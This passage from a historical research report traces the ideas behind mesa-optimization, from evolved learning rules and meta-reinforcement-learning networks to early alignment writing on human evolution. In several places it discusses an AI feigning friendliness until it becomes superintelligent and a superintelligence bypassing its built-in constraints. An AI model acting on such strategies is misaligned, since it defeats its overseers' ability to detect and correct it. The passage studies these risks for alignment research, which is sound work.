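which is the delta rule, a standard method from around 1960. The worked example in the previous section used the same rule to learn to triple a number. Another of the ten runs found the delta rule with a smaller step, and two more found slight variations, such as $8(a - 0.5)(t - o)$. Chalmers acknowledged having chosen a formula that could express the delta rule, and that a more ambitious search would face the problem of designing such an encoding without knowing the answer. Yoshua and Samy Bengio were also tuning synaptic rules with an outer search that year, but their report is not among Chalmers's references.

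Chalmers then tested how well the evolved rules worked on new tasks. Rules evolved on 20 tasks scored 91.9 per cent on ten new ones, almost the same as on the original 20. Rules evolved on a single task scored 89.7 per cent on that task but only 53 per cent on others, barely better than chance. Evolving the rules on about ten tasks was enough to eliminate this difference.

The formula helps explain the failure because several of its terms do not contain $t$, so a rule can push weights in a fixed direction whatever the correct answers are. With only one task, pushing towards that task's solution works well enough. Chalmers described such a rule as a developmental process for an inborn ability rather than as learning, and concluded that constant environments favour innate mechanisms while diverse ones favour general learning. A rule that appears to learn in the environment where it evolved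 may therefore turn out elsewhere not to be learning. As with the fixed-weight networks, such a failure is not evidence of a different goal, and the experimenter still supplied the training signal. Chalmers suggested trying the same approach on reinforcement learning.

### Agents that inherit what counts as good

David Ackley and Michael Littman, of the telephone research company Bellcore, removed the experimenter's feedback. In *Out of Control* (1994), the journalist Kevin Kelly reported that Ackley was looking for the least informative teacher possible and had settled on death. The simulation in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (Ackley and Littman, 1992) has no score for good behaviour. Agents wander around a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, walls to bump into and trees to hide in. They reproduce if they gather enough energy and die if they starve or suffer too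 much injury.

An agent that learns during its life needs feedback far more often than once, at its death. Ackley and Littman gave each agent two small neural networks:

- The *evaluation network* turns what the agent senses into a single number for how good its situation is. The agent inherits the weights of this network, and they never change during its life.
- The *action network* turns the same input into a movement. The agent inherits its starting weights, and learning then alters them.

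The learning signal is the change in the agent's own evaluation from one step to the next:

$$r_t = E(x_t) - E(x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is what the agent senses at step $t$ and $E$ is the evaluation network. The action network picks its two output bits, which together code for a direction, partly at random. If $r_t$ is positive, training makes the same bits more likely in that situation. If $r_t$ is negative, training makes the opposite bits more likely. Ackley and Littman had introduced this method in *Generalization and Scaling in Reinforcement Learning*.

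Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation from scratch because the original paper left out the learning rates, a formal description of the networks' inputs and the code. In their version, an agent senses a plant three steps to the north as 0.67 and one two steps away as 0.83. Suppose the evaluation network gives this input a weight of 2 and everything else a weight of 0. With the usual S-shaped output function $\sigma$, a step north raises the evaluation from $\sigma(1.33) = 0.79$ to $\sigma(1.67) = 0.84$. Because the evaluation rises, the learning signal is positive, and the agent becomes more likely to walk towards plants.

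If a mutation has made the weight −2, the same step lowers the evaluation from 0.21 to 0.16, so the agent learns to avoid plants, and learning this well makes it starve sooner. Its learning works, but it serves an objective that evolution will tend to remove. In the later vocabulary, natural selection is the base optimizer and the evaluation network holds something very like a mesa-objective.

Two features make these agents a borderline case of mesa-optimization as Hubinger and colleagues defined it. The agent represents an objective explicitly, but it does not compare possible moves before choosing one. Any search takes place over its lifetime, as it tries actions and keeps those that its evaluation network favours. Ackley and Littman also designed the two-network structure themselves, and evolution determined what the evaluation network favoured.

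#### Learning and evolution, separately and together

Ackley and Littman compared populations that both learned and evolved with populations that only learned or only evolved. They also included agents with fixed random weights and agents that moved at random. Populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest. Learning alone came second, well ahead of evolution alone, which they attributed to a good evaluation function being easier to find than a good action function.

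A rough calculation, covering only the inputs for plants in the four directions, supports them. A random evaluation network has the right sign for all four with probability $(1/2)^4$, or 1 in 16. A random action network chooses the right one of four movements in every case with probability $(1/4)^4$, or 1 in 256. An agent whose evaluation network has the right signs can learn the movements for itself.

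The original paper reported no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of up to 2,000 steps for each kind of population and recorded how long each population took to die out.

| Population | Mean survival in steps | Trials that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 479 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 347 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | 133 |
| Random movement | 864 | 132 |
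| Evolution only | 837 | 92 |

The combination again does better than learning alone, by about 6 per cent, and with standard errors below eight steps the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Oddly, evolution alone does worse than random movement. Two thousand steps may be too short for selection to have much effect. If so, most of the benefit in these trials came from agents learning with evaluation networks that selection had barely changed, and the trials cannot show what happens to inherited goals over many generations.

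#### What happened to the goals in the long run

For that, Ackley and Littman let one successful population run far beyond the limit they had set for the others. It survived for nearly nine million steps before it died out. They tracked how quickly different groups of genes changed. Selection removes harmful mutations, so the genes that an agent depends on change slowly, while genes that make no difference drift at random.

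Early in the run, the genes for evaluating plants were more stable than the genes for acting on them. Agents relied on an inherited liking for food to learn how to get it. Later, the genes for approaching plants became the stable ones, and the evaluation genes were freer to drift. The learned behaviour had become inborn, as Baldwin had proposed, which fits Hinton and Nowlan's remark about traits that began as ancestors' goals.

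Ackley and Littman called a related effect "shielding", in which a well-adapted action network can protect a badly adapted evaluation network from selection. For example, an agent might flee from carnivores from birth but inherit an evaluation network that rates their presence as good. As long as it keeps its distance, it seldom has the chance to learn to approach them, so it survives and passes on both networks. If it met carnivores more often, learning would start to undo its tendency to flee.

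This is the closest the early simulations come to a misaligned inner objective that persists because it does not show in behaviour. It resembles pseudo-alignment more than deceptive alignment, since the agent has no model of selection and so no reason to hide anything. Ackley and Littman presented it as a discovery about evolution and learning, and did not warn that someone might build a harmful machine this way. Their stated aim was to find out whether learning could work with natural selection as the only feedback.

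According to Kelly's *Out of Control*, Ackley tried to improve some successful agents by hand, editing their genes so that they could use resources they had overlooked. The edited agents individually did better than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. In this report's terms, this is closer to an outer alignment problem, because he improved individual success at the expense of the group's survival, which was what he cared about.

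### The best reward for a limited learner

Reinforcement learning usually takes the reward function as given and asks how an agent can earn as much reward as possible. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function an agent ought to have in the first place, if what matters in the end is its evolutionary fitness. Jonathan Sorg joined them for a fuller account, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. Their *optimal reward* is

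$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R}\; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P}\;\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,M\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

For each candidate reward function $r$ in the set $R$, a learning agent $A$ learns from $r$ in an environment $M$ drawn from the range $P$ of environments it may face. This produces a life history $h$ with fitness $F(h)$. The average fitness over many lives and environments is the expected fitness of an agent that learns with $r$, and $r^*$ is the candidate with the highest average. The agent never receives $F$ itself unless $F$ is the reward chosen.

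If $R$ includes a reward equal to fitness, $r^*$ cannot do worse than that reward, because $r^*$ is the reward in $R$ that leads to the highest fitness. Singh and colleagues found that it often did better. They tested many candidate reward functions directly, rather than simulating generations of animals, and compared the fitness each produced.

#### Hunger and thirst

One of their environments is a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty. After it drinks, it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, whether or not it is thirsty, so the obvious reward would be 1 on those steps and 0 on all others.

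Singh and colleagues found that agents did better with a reward that also depended on thirst. To see why, suppose the food and water are in opposite corners, at least ten moves apart. An untrained agent rewarded only for food must drink by accident and then wander to the food before it is thirsty again. It doesn't take the shortest route, but even if it did, with a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty on each move, it would arrive in time on only about $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent, of its trips.

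When it does finally eat, a simple learning method gives most of the credit to the last action. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow from action $a$ in situation $s$, and updates it by

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $s'$ is the next situation, $\alpha$ is a step size and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The first meal raises the estimate for eating at the food. The next successful trip raises the estimate for the move just before that, and so on. The knowledge that drinking is worthwhile has to travel back through about ten moves, one at a time. With a reward for not being thirsty, the agent learns the value of water from its first drink, and the long problem becomes two shorter ones.

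The size of the extra reward also matters. If it is too large, the agent gets the most reward by staying beside the water and never eating. The search over reward functions rules out rewards this large, because an agent that never eats has no fitness.

A proxy reward would not help an agent that already knew how its world worked and could calculate the best plan. Such an agent could maximize fitness directly, and any other goal could at best lead to the same behaviour. The proxy helps because the learner is limited, in this case by its short life and slow method of assigning credit. Singh and colleagues found that the best reward also depended on lifespan in another simulated world, where the agent could eat bait immediately or use it to catch more valuable fish. The best rewards led short-lived agents to eat the bait, since they had no time to learn to fish, and longer-lived agents to fish.

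#### Why designers might want a different inner goal

Singh and colleagues' main conclusion was that there is no sharp computational difference between what psychologists call extrinsic rewards, such as food, and intrinsic rewards, such as the pleasure of exploring. Both can result from the same pressure for fitness, and they differ only in how directly the rewarding activity contributes to fitness.

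*The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg's 2011 doctoral thesis, puts a human designer in the place of evolution. Designers normally use one reward function both to judge an agent and to guide its learning. Sorg separated these two roles, so the agent's reward may differ from the designer's. If the agent is limited, the designer can get more of what they want by giving it a goal they do not share. For example, a designer may penalize an agent for entering places that it models poorly, even when those places are harmless, because its plans there are likely to be bad.

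This account explicitly distinguishes an outer criterion from an inner one and treats the difference between them as a tool. The tool could fail outside the environments in $P$, because the formula averages only over those. If thirst no longer kept the agent from eating, the previously best reward would still lead it to make pointless trips to the water, and a better learner would make those trips more efficiently. Alignment writers made much the same argument about human evolution, and Hubinger and colleagues later wrote a similar two-level formula and argued that proxies save computation. In Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg's work, the designer chose the inner reward deliberately and could measure its effect on fitness before adopting it.

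## Trained networks that run their own reinforcement learning, 2016 to 2018

In 2016, deep learning researchers returned to networks that learn without changing their weights, and two groups applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Unlike the networks of 2001, which were given the correct answers, the new ones received only their own actions and the rewards that followed, and had to choose their next actions from these. The experiments are good evidence that training can produce a learning algorithm inside a network, but much weaker evidence that the algorithm searches or has a goal of its own.

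Researchers wanted systems that learned new tasks faster. Deep reinforcement learning had reached high scores on Atari video games, but Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *RL²* that mastering one game took the equivalent of nearly 40 days of continuous play, while a human player had needed two hours. They attributed the difference to a lack of prior knowledge, since each system started from scratch. Training a network on many related tasks was a way to supply that knowledge.

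### A network that trains another network

Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, replaced the hand-written update rule of gradient descent with a recurrent network $m$. The network under training has weights $\theta$ and loss $f$. The learned optimizer has weights $\phi$ and a memory $h$, and at each step it receives the gradient and outputs a change $g_t$:

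$$(g_t, h_{t+1}) = m(\nabla f(\theta_t), h_t; \phi), \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + g_t$$

The outer training adjusts $\phi$ by gradient descent to make the losses along the way small, averaged over many functions $f$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_f\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(\theta_t)\Big]$$

The researchers wanted a low loss at the end of the run, but they counted the loss at every step because the final loss alone would have provided a training signal only from the last step. To keep the optimizer small, they applied the same LSTM, with two layers of 20 units, to each weight and kept a separate memory for each.

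The learned optimizer outperformed four standard methods, including Adam and plain gradient descent, on random quadratic functions of ten variables and at training a 20-unit network to recognize handwritten digits. Each standard method had a tuned step size. The learned optimizer had been trained on runs of 100 steps, but it stayed ahead when a run continued to 200 steps, and when the digit network had 40 units or a second hidden layer. It failed when the digit network used a different activation function, because this changed the training dynamics too much.

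This is meta-optimization. The optimizer receives the gradient of the same loss that is summed in the outer criterion, so it has as little room for a different goal as the 2001 networks had.

### Reward in place of the correct answer

RL² and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) appeared in the same month. Wang and colleagues, at DeepMind, described RL² as parallel work that was reported while they were completing their own. The two groups therefore developed their methods independently, although both knew the 2001 papers.

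Both groups trained a recurrent network on tasks drawn at random from a family $D$. At each step the network receives the current observation $x_t$, its previous action and the reward for that action, and chooses what to do next:

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}; \theta), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t; \theta)$$

The outer algorithm, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, adjusts $\theta$ to increase the total reward over the whole time that the network spends on a task:

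$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim D}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

(In practice later rewards may count for less.) In RL² a task can last for several episodes, and the network keeps its memory across them until a new task begins. An action that earns nothing now but reveals something about the task can therefore raise $J$, so the outer training favours networks that explore early and use what they find.

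### A two-armed bandit with frozen weights

A bandit problem is a choice among slot-machine arms that pay out with unknown probabilities. Wang and colleagues' simplest experiment used two arms, each giving a reward of 1 or 0, with probabilities redrawn for every episode of 100 pulls. They trained an LSTM with 48 units for 20,000 episodes, then set the learning rate to zero and tested it on 300 new episodes.

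A good player has to keep track of each arm's wins and losses. If every payout probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at first, the best estimate of an arm's payout probability after $s$ wins and $f$ losses is $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$. This formula shows what a good player needs to track, but nobody read these numbers out of the network's memory.

1. The memory is empty, and both arms have an estimate of 1/2. The agent pulls the left arm and gets nothing, so the estimate for the left arm falls to 1/3.
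2. The action "left" and the reward 0 enter the network as inputs and change its activations. The right arm now looks better. The agent pulls it and wins, which raises its estimate to 2/3.
3. It pulls the right arm again and wins (3/4), then loses (3/5). The right arm is still ahead, so the agent stays with it.
4. If the left arm pays more often in the next episode, the same weights will produce a different series of activations, and the agent will probably end up on the left.

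However, the best strategy is sometimes to pull the arm with the lower estimate in order to learn more about it. Suppose the left arm has won three times in five pulls, for an estimate of 0.57, and the right arm is untried. There is a 43 per cent chance that the right arm pays more often than 0.57. Finding out is worthwhile with 95 pulls left, but not on the last pull. A good player therefore needs to know how many pulls are left, and Wang and colleagues gave the network the number of the current pull.

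They measured regret, the expected reward lost by not always pulling the better arm:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p^* - p_{a_t})$$

The trained network had lower regret than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB. Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout probability for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest draw. UCB adds a bonus for arms it has seldom tried. The network did worse than the Gittins index, which is optimal or nearly optimal on such problems. Wang and colleagues tried 100 training configurations, picked the best five using half of the test episodes, and plotted their average results on the other half.

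### How far the learned algorithms reached

Duan and colleagues tested more arms and longer tasks. The table gives the total reward, averaged over 1,000 bandit problems, for some of their settings.

| Pulls and arms | Random | Thompson sampling | UCB | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls, 5 arms | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 pulls, 10 arms | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
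| 500 pulls, 5 arms | 249.8 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 pulls, 50 arms | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² matched or slightly beat the published methods on short tasks, partly because most of those methods are designed to perform well in the very long run. It fell clearly behind with 50 arms and 500 pulls. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it then matched the index's performance. The network could carry out a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found, so the outer search had limited its performance.

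The pattern was similar in random environments with ten states and five actions. Over 10 episodes RL² earned 156.2, against 150.2 for the best of the other methods, but over 100 episodes it earned 1,913.7 against 1,973.9.

In the last experiment, the agent had to find a target in a maze using only images, then find it again in the same maze. Successful searches took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In mazes larger than any used in training, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and explored the maze again. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the random starting weights.

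### Evidence for a separate learning procedure

Wang and colleagues claimed that their network implements a second reinforcement learning procedure, separate from the one that trained it. The simplest support is that without the reward signal as an input, performance on every bandit task fell to chance. Since the weights were frozen, the network must have improved within an episode because rewards changed its activations.

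Other experiments showed that this inner procedure differs from the outer one. In one, the payout probabilities jumped often in some episodes and rarely in others. Old results become outdated faster when jumps are frequent, so a good learner should then change its estimates more after each new result. Wang and colleagues fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule from psychology to the network's choices. Like the rule that learned to triple a number, it corrects an estimate, here the value of an arm, by a fraction $\alpha$ of the latest error. The fitted $\alpha$ was higher in the volatile episodes, although nobody had programmed the network to adjust it. The fit improved when they allowed for some unexplained choices, so the network was probably not following exactly this rule.

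Another task gave the network five pulls on eleven arms. One arm paid 5, nine paid 1, and the eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, with the amount indicating which arm paid 5. A payout of 0.2, for example, meant arm 2. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first, then the arm it pointed to. This strategy earns 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the other arms one by one until one pays 5.

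Wang and colleagues tested their agent on images by adapting an experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, in which monkeys chose between two objects, one of which always hid food. The agent saw two pictures that had not appeared in training and had to learn which one brought a reward. Successful agents guessed on the first trial and chose correctly from then on, as the monkeys had. With the better of two architectures, 43 per cent of training runs produced agents that did this.

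### Adaptation without search

These results show that the networks adapt, but Hubinger and colleagues use "optimizer" only for systems that search through options. The eleven-armed task needs no search, because a list of ten rules would solve it, starting with "on a signal of 0.1, pull arm 1". The network also doesn't need to represent a payout of 5 as desirable, because the outer training has already found the profitable response to each signal.

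The same holds for the two-armed bandit. Four counts, the wins and losses on each arm, contain everything that past pulls reveal about the arms. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) described the memory of such networks as a machine that steps from one set of such summary statistics to the next. Over 100 pulls, about 4.4 million combinations of counts are possible, and a table could give the best action for each. A network that approximates this table would explore and exploit very well without comparing any plans.

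Wang and colleagues' best evidence for something like planning came from a two-step task that neuroscientists use. Action 1 leads to state A with probability 0.75 and to state B otherwise, and action 2 does the reverse. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and which state has the higher probability changes between episodes.

Suppose action 2 leads to state A, which it rarely does, and the agent receives a reward. A simple learner that repeats rewarded actions will choose action 2 again, but an agent that plans with a model of the task will switch to action 1, since that usually leads to A. If A is the good state, the average reward is 0.7 for action 1 and only 0.3 for action 2. The network switched, although the algorithm that trained it uses no model of the environment.

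However, the chances of reaching A and B never changed between episodes, so the outer training could store the rule "if A has been yielding rewards, take action 1" in the weights. The agent would then only need to remember which state had been yielding rewards. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that a system without planning can show the same pattern, and suspected that their network was such a system. They thought training on more varied tasks might produce something closer to planning. They cited a 2007 study in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes approximated dynamic programming, a standard way of computing the best route.

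A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, an Alignment Forum post about this work, objected to the excitement over the result. The commenter argued that basic theory already implies that an agent's actions must depend on what it has observed so far when it cannot see which arm is best. This is an objection to calling the result surprising, not to the finding itself.

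Alver and Precup (2021), in *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, similarly proposed that the activations represent the agent's beliefs about which task it faces, and reported several small experiments that support this. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, found that trained networks behave like ideal Bayesian players on prediction and bandit tasks and have a similar computational structure. Both findings are consistent with a network that updates beliefs and then applies a stored response. How such networks turn moment-to-moment decisions into long-term strategies was still the central question of *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026).

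### Planners that the designers built in

In other systems from 2017 and 2018 the designers supplied the planning procedure, or parts of it, and left training to shape the rest. Srinivas, Jabri and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Planning Networks*, built a robot controller that receives one image of the current scene and one of the goal. A learned encoder turns each image into a list of numbers, and a learned model predicts how that list changes with each action. The planner starts with a random series of actions $\hat{a}$ and improves it by gradient descent on the distance between the predicted final state and the goal:

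$$L_{\text{plan}} = \lVert \hat{x}_{\text{final}} - x_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2$$

The outer training has a different criterion, the distance between the finished plan and the actions $a^*$ of an expert:

$$L_{\text{imitate}} = \lVert \hat{a} - a^* \rVert^2$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the model so that planning produces the expert's actions. The system therefore has an explicit inner objective that differs from the outer one. Its designers wrote the formula for the inner objective, but training determined which states count as close to the goal.

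There is also behavioural evidence of search here, because more planning led to better actions. With 20,000 demonstrations, a simulated arm reached its target among obstacles in 38.1 per cent of tests after 40 planning steps and in 64.4 per cent after 160. The expert succeeded in 73.1 per cent.

Srinivas and colleagues came close to describing a conflict between inner and outer objectives. They warned that a learned model may not suit the task, so that plans are "sub-optimal even if the planning objective is optimized". They were concerned about performance, and their remedy was to train the whole planner on the outer objective. They also reported unintended behaviour in a simulated humanoid rewarded using the learned distance. Because an episode ended when the humanoid fell, it stayed near the side walls to keep its balance instead of heading for the goal. The designers' incentives are enough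 to explain this, without any separate inner goal.

TreeQN, which Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017), in *TreeQN and ATreeC*, designed for video games, builds a small tree of possible futures before each move. A learned model predicts the state $z'$ and reward $r$ that would follow each action, and the tree passes values back from its tips. In its simplest form the rule is

$$Q(z,a) = r(z,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(z',a')$$

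with a learned estimate of value at the last level. In the game Seaquest, a tree one step deep scored 9,302, against 3,465 for a comparable system without a tree. A second step did not help consistently, and in Seaquest it lowered the score to 8,241.

When Farquhar and colleagues inspected the trees, they found that the actions on the highest-scoring branches "are frequently not taken in future timesteps". Training had made the tree useful but not a reliable plan. They noted that TreeQN could also be seen as a method that doesn't plan and just has a tree-shaped network. Building a planner into a network therefore doesn't prove that the trained system plans.

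*Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) left more of the procedure to training. Its agent has a "manager" that decides whether to act or to imagine an action first, a "controller" that proposes actions, a learned model that predicts their results, and a memory. In one task, the agent steered a spaceship past five planets, and its errors fell as it was allowed to imagine more actions. It imagined fewer actions as the penalty for imagining rose, and none when the penalty was high enough.

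In a maze task with a perfect model, the manager could continue an imagined route or start again from the agent's real position. Having this choice brought the average reward about 25 per cent closer to the optimum than either of two fixed strategies did. Pascanu and colleagues deliberately trained the manager on both the task and a penalty for imagining, but the controller and memory on the task alone.

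### Which older work the papers cite

The table lists the main works of the 1980s and 1990s that the six papers name as background.

| Paper | On learned learning | On other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Andrychowicz and colleagues | Schmidhuber 1987, 1992, 1993 and 1997; the Bengios and Cloutier 1990 and 1995; Cotter and Conwell 1990; Thrun and Pratt 1998; Younger 1999 | Sutton 1992 and Schraudolph 1999 on adapting step sizes |
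| Duan and colleagues | None | Singh 1992 and Perkins and Precup 1999 on reusable skills |
| Wang and colleagues | Cotter and Conwell 1990; Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering 1996; Thrun and Pratt 1998; Younger 1999 | Hochreiter and Schmidhuber 1997 on the LSTM |
| Pascanu and colleagues | None | Horvitz 1988 and Russell and Wefald 1991 on which computations are worth their cost; Sutton 1991 on learning from a model |
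| Farquhar and colleagues | None | Sutton 1990 on learning from a model |
| Srinivas and colleagues | None | Schmidhuber 1990 on planning with a learned model |

All three papers from 2016 also cite the 2001 work of Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell. Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote that their approach builds on it, Duan and colleagues named the Younger paper among their inspirations, and Wang and colleagues presented their method as an extension of Hochreiter's to reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also credited Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering with what appears to be the first use of the term "meta-RL".

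The later papers did not always describe the older work accurately. Duan and colleagues placed Hochreiter's 2001 paper among studies in which one system makes explicit updates to another, but in its experiments, as in RL², a single network learned through changes in its own activations.

None of the six papers cites the simulations of Hinton and Nowlan, Chalmers, or Ackley and Littman, or the work on optimal rewards. The research on learned algorithms had a continuous line of citation back to 1990 and earlier, but the research on inherited goals had no visible part in it. Nor does any of the six discuss a trained network that might pursue an unintended goal. Wang and colleagues wrote that the learned algorithm "can differ from the original one in arbitrary ways", but they meant its learning rate, its exploration and how it updates its behaviour, and they credited these differences for its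 fast learning.

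## Human evolution as the model case in early alignment writing

The worry that a trained system might pursue a goal of its own came separately, from the example of human evolution. Alignment writers had worked out most of the example by 2007, but at first they used it to explain human desires or to argue that a superintelligent AI would be hard to control. None of the main texts from 2001 to 2008 argued that training a machine would produce an optimizer whose goal differed from the training criterion.

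### The argument in four steps

1. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, whether through their carriers' own children or through relatives. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness.
2. It has produced human minds that pursue other things, such as sweet food, sex, status and knowledge.
3. In ancestral conditions, pursuing those things usually led to more descendants. In modern conditions it often does not. With contraception, for example, people can have sex without having children.
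4. So training an AI system on some criterion need not give the system that criterion as its goal.

The first three steps are about biology, and a writer can accept them without holding any view about AI. The fourth is an inference that assumes training resembles natural selection in whatever respect produced the human outcome.

The conclusion also has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is only that such a mismatch is possible, and one clear example is enough to establish that. The strong form is that machine training *will* produce an optimizer with a goal of its own, which requires showing that the same causes operate in training.

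### Evolution in "Creating Friendly AI"

The earliest of these texts is Yudkowsky's (2001) *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length plan for a benevolent AI. In it, Yudkowsky quoted the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who held that organisms are best seen as "adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers". The Singularity Institute, which published the text, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and supported the work on the 2019 paper.

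Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with an imaginary creature that benefits from reaching the number 67. It has inherited separate reflexes, such as adding 5 to 62 and 4 to 63. An observer who thinks the creature is aiming for 67 will expect it to add 6 to 61, but it may add 8 because no reflex for 61 has evolved yet. If 68 becomes the best number, the reflexes have to change one at a time. A general ability to subtract from a target would have to evolve only once, but natural selection cannot plan ahead. In the later vocabulary, the creature with separate reflexes is not an optimizer, but a creature that stores a target and calculates its distance from it is closer to being one.

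When Yudkowsky turned to AI, he concluded almost the opposite of the later argument, namely that an AI's inner goal converges on the selection criterion. Suppose someone copies an AI many times, mutates the copies blindly and keeps the best chess players. The original's goals would collapse into the simplest one that produces good play, "Win at chess". Even an explicit desire to reproduce, with winning as the means, would eventually disappear because it adds nothing to the play. The danger is that the criterion omits everything else people care about, which is a failure of outer alignment.

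The passage contains a hint of the later view. Yudkowsky expected the chess AI to evolve an instinct for preserving pawns but none for preserving its own memory system, because only the pawns are ever threatened. Protecting pawns is a proxy for winning, and it would mislead a player when sacrificing a pawn would win. Yudkowsky did not make this point himself. He did warn that blind evolution erases any sensitivity to context that the tests do not measure, and he doubted that any test could cover contexts as varied as those of the real world. He advised against using evolution at all.

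The same document describes the motive behind deceptive alignment. Yudkowsky wrote that if an AI capable of social reasoning acquired the wrong goals, its best course would be to feign friendliness until it was superintelligent. He proposed a "flight recorder" that would log every input to a deterministic computer, so that investigators could reconstruct any past state of the AI and look for the moment when it decided to hide its intentions. In this scenario, the AI hides its intentions from its programmers after its goals have gone wrong. The scenario does not include the central idea of the 2019 account, that an AI might deceive in order to influence how a training process will change it.

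### Wei Dai and the genes' failed control

In a 2003 message to the SL4 mailing list, which the wiki entry on mesa-optimization mentions, Wei Dai applied the example of human evolution to AI. Dai asked why people are not faithful servants of their genes. Whole societies had fallen below replacement fertility, even though they were richer than any before them.

Dai's explanation was that ideas evolve faster than genes. On this account, two things had kept human brains "friendly" to genes. One was built-in desires, which technologies such as birth control make easy to bypass. The other was beliefs learned in childhood that justify having children, the best that evolution had produced being belief in a God who wants humans to be fertile. From the printing press onwards, better communication helped rival ideas spread faster than these defences could adapt.

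Dai expected humans to have the same trouble with a superintelligence. It could easily bypass any built-in desires or constraints, and it might find the arguments for being friendly to humans as silly as many people now find the religious argument for fertility. Dai also saw some reason for optimism, because an AI need not depend on ideas picked up from others. Developers could build only one AI, or prevent several from discussing philosophy with each other.

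Unlike the chess example, this made the comparison between genes and AI designers explicit. However, the message does not describe a training process. The designers install desires and constraints, and the AI later gets around them or argues itself out of them. In the maze with red doors, by contrast, the agent never had the intended goal. Dai later recalled that the message went mostly unnoticed.

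### Why people want things other than fitness

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in two essays in November 2007. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* uses taste buds as its example. In ancestral conditions, a liking for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories. The same taste buds now lead people to ice cream and chocolate, and overeating can reduce a person's chances of having children. Nobody deliberately maximizing their genetic fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving.

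The essay argues more generally that a designer's purpose is not a property of the thing designed. A Phillips screwdriver does not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw, even though its designer meant it to turn screws. Natural selection has no designer's intention behind it, only a long history of ancestors who liked sugar and reproduced. "Risks from Learned Optimization" opens with a very similar distinction between what a system is optimized to do and what it optimizes for, but does not cite the essay.

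In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why evolution did not produce minds that care only about fitness. He argued that such minds are possible in principle. They would not need a separate urge to eat, because they would know that starving prevents reproduction. They would also have no interest in contraception or in sweets that harmed their health.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons why evolution did not produce brains that pursue fitness directly. The main one was that natural selection is too simple a process to redesign a whole brain at once. Fitness is also an abstract idea that no human brain held until recently, and an animal would need a great deal of knowledge to act on it. Animals were also learning from rewards for millions of years before any could plan far ahead. Sugar eaten in autumn becomes fat that helps an animal survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer.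 A brain that could not follow this chain could still learn to get more apples if apples tasted good. When brains capable of planning appeared, they made plans to obtain the existing rewards.

The result differs from the orderly goal system that Yudkowsky had described in 2001, in which a means takes its value from its end:

$$D(\text{means}) = p \times D(\text{end})$$

Here $D$ is desirability and $p$ is the chance that the means leads to the end. Suppose people valued sex only as a means to having children, and a child had a value of 100. With a one-in-five chance of conception, sex would be worth 20. With a contraceptive that reduced the chance to one in 500, it would be worth 0.2. Contraception does not reduce human desire for sex in this way, because that desire was never calculated from the value of having children.

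The two essays establish the first three steps of the argument and give a plausible cause for the mismatch. Neither argues that AI training would produce a similar one, and they leave open whether the same cause is present in machine learning. Yudkowsky also did not treat the mismatch as a disaster. He was glad that humans had ended up with so many desires, which shows that whether such a result counts as a failure depends on whose goals we judge it by.

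### Optimizers made by an optimizer

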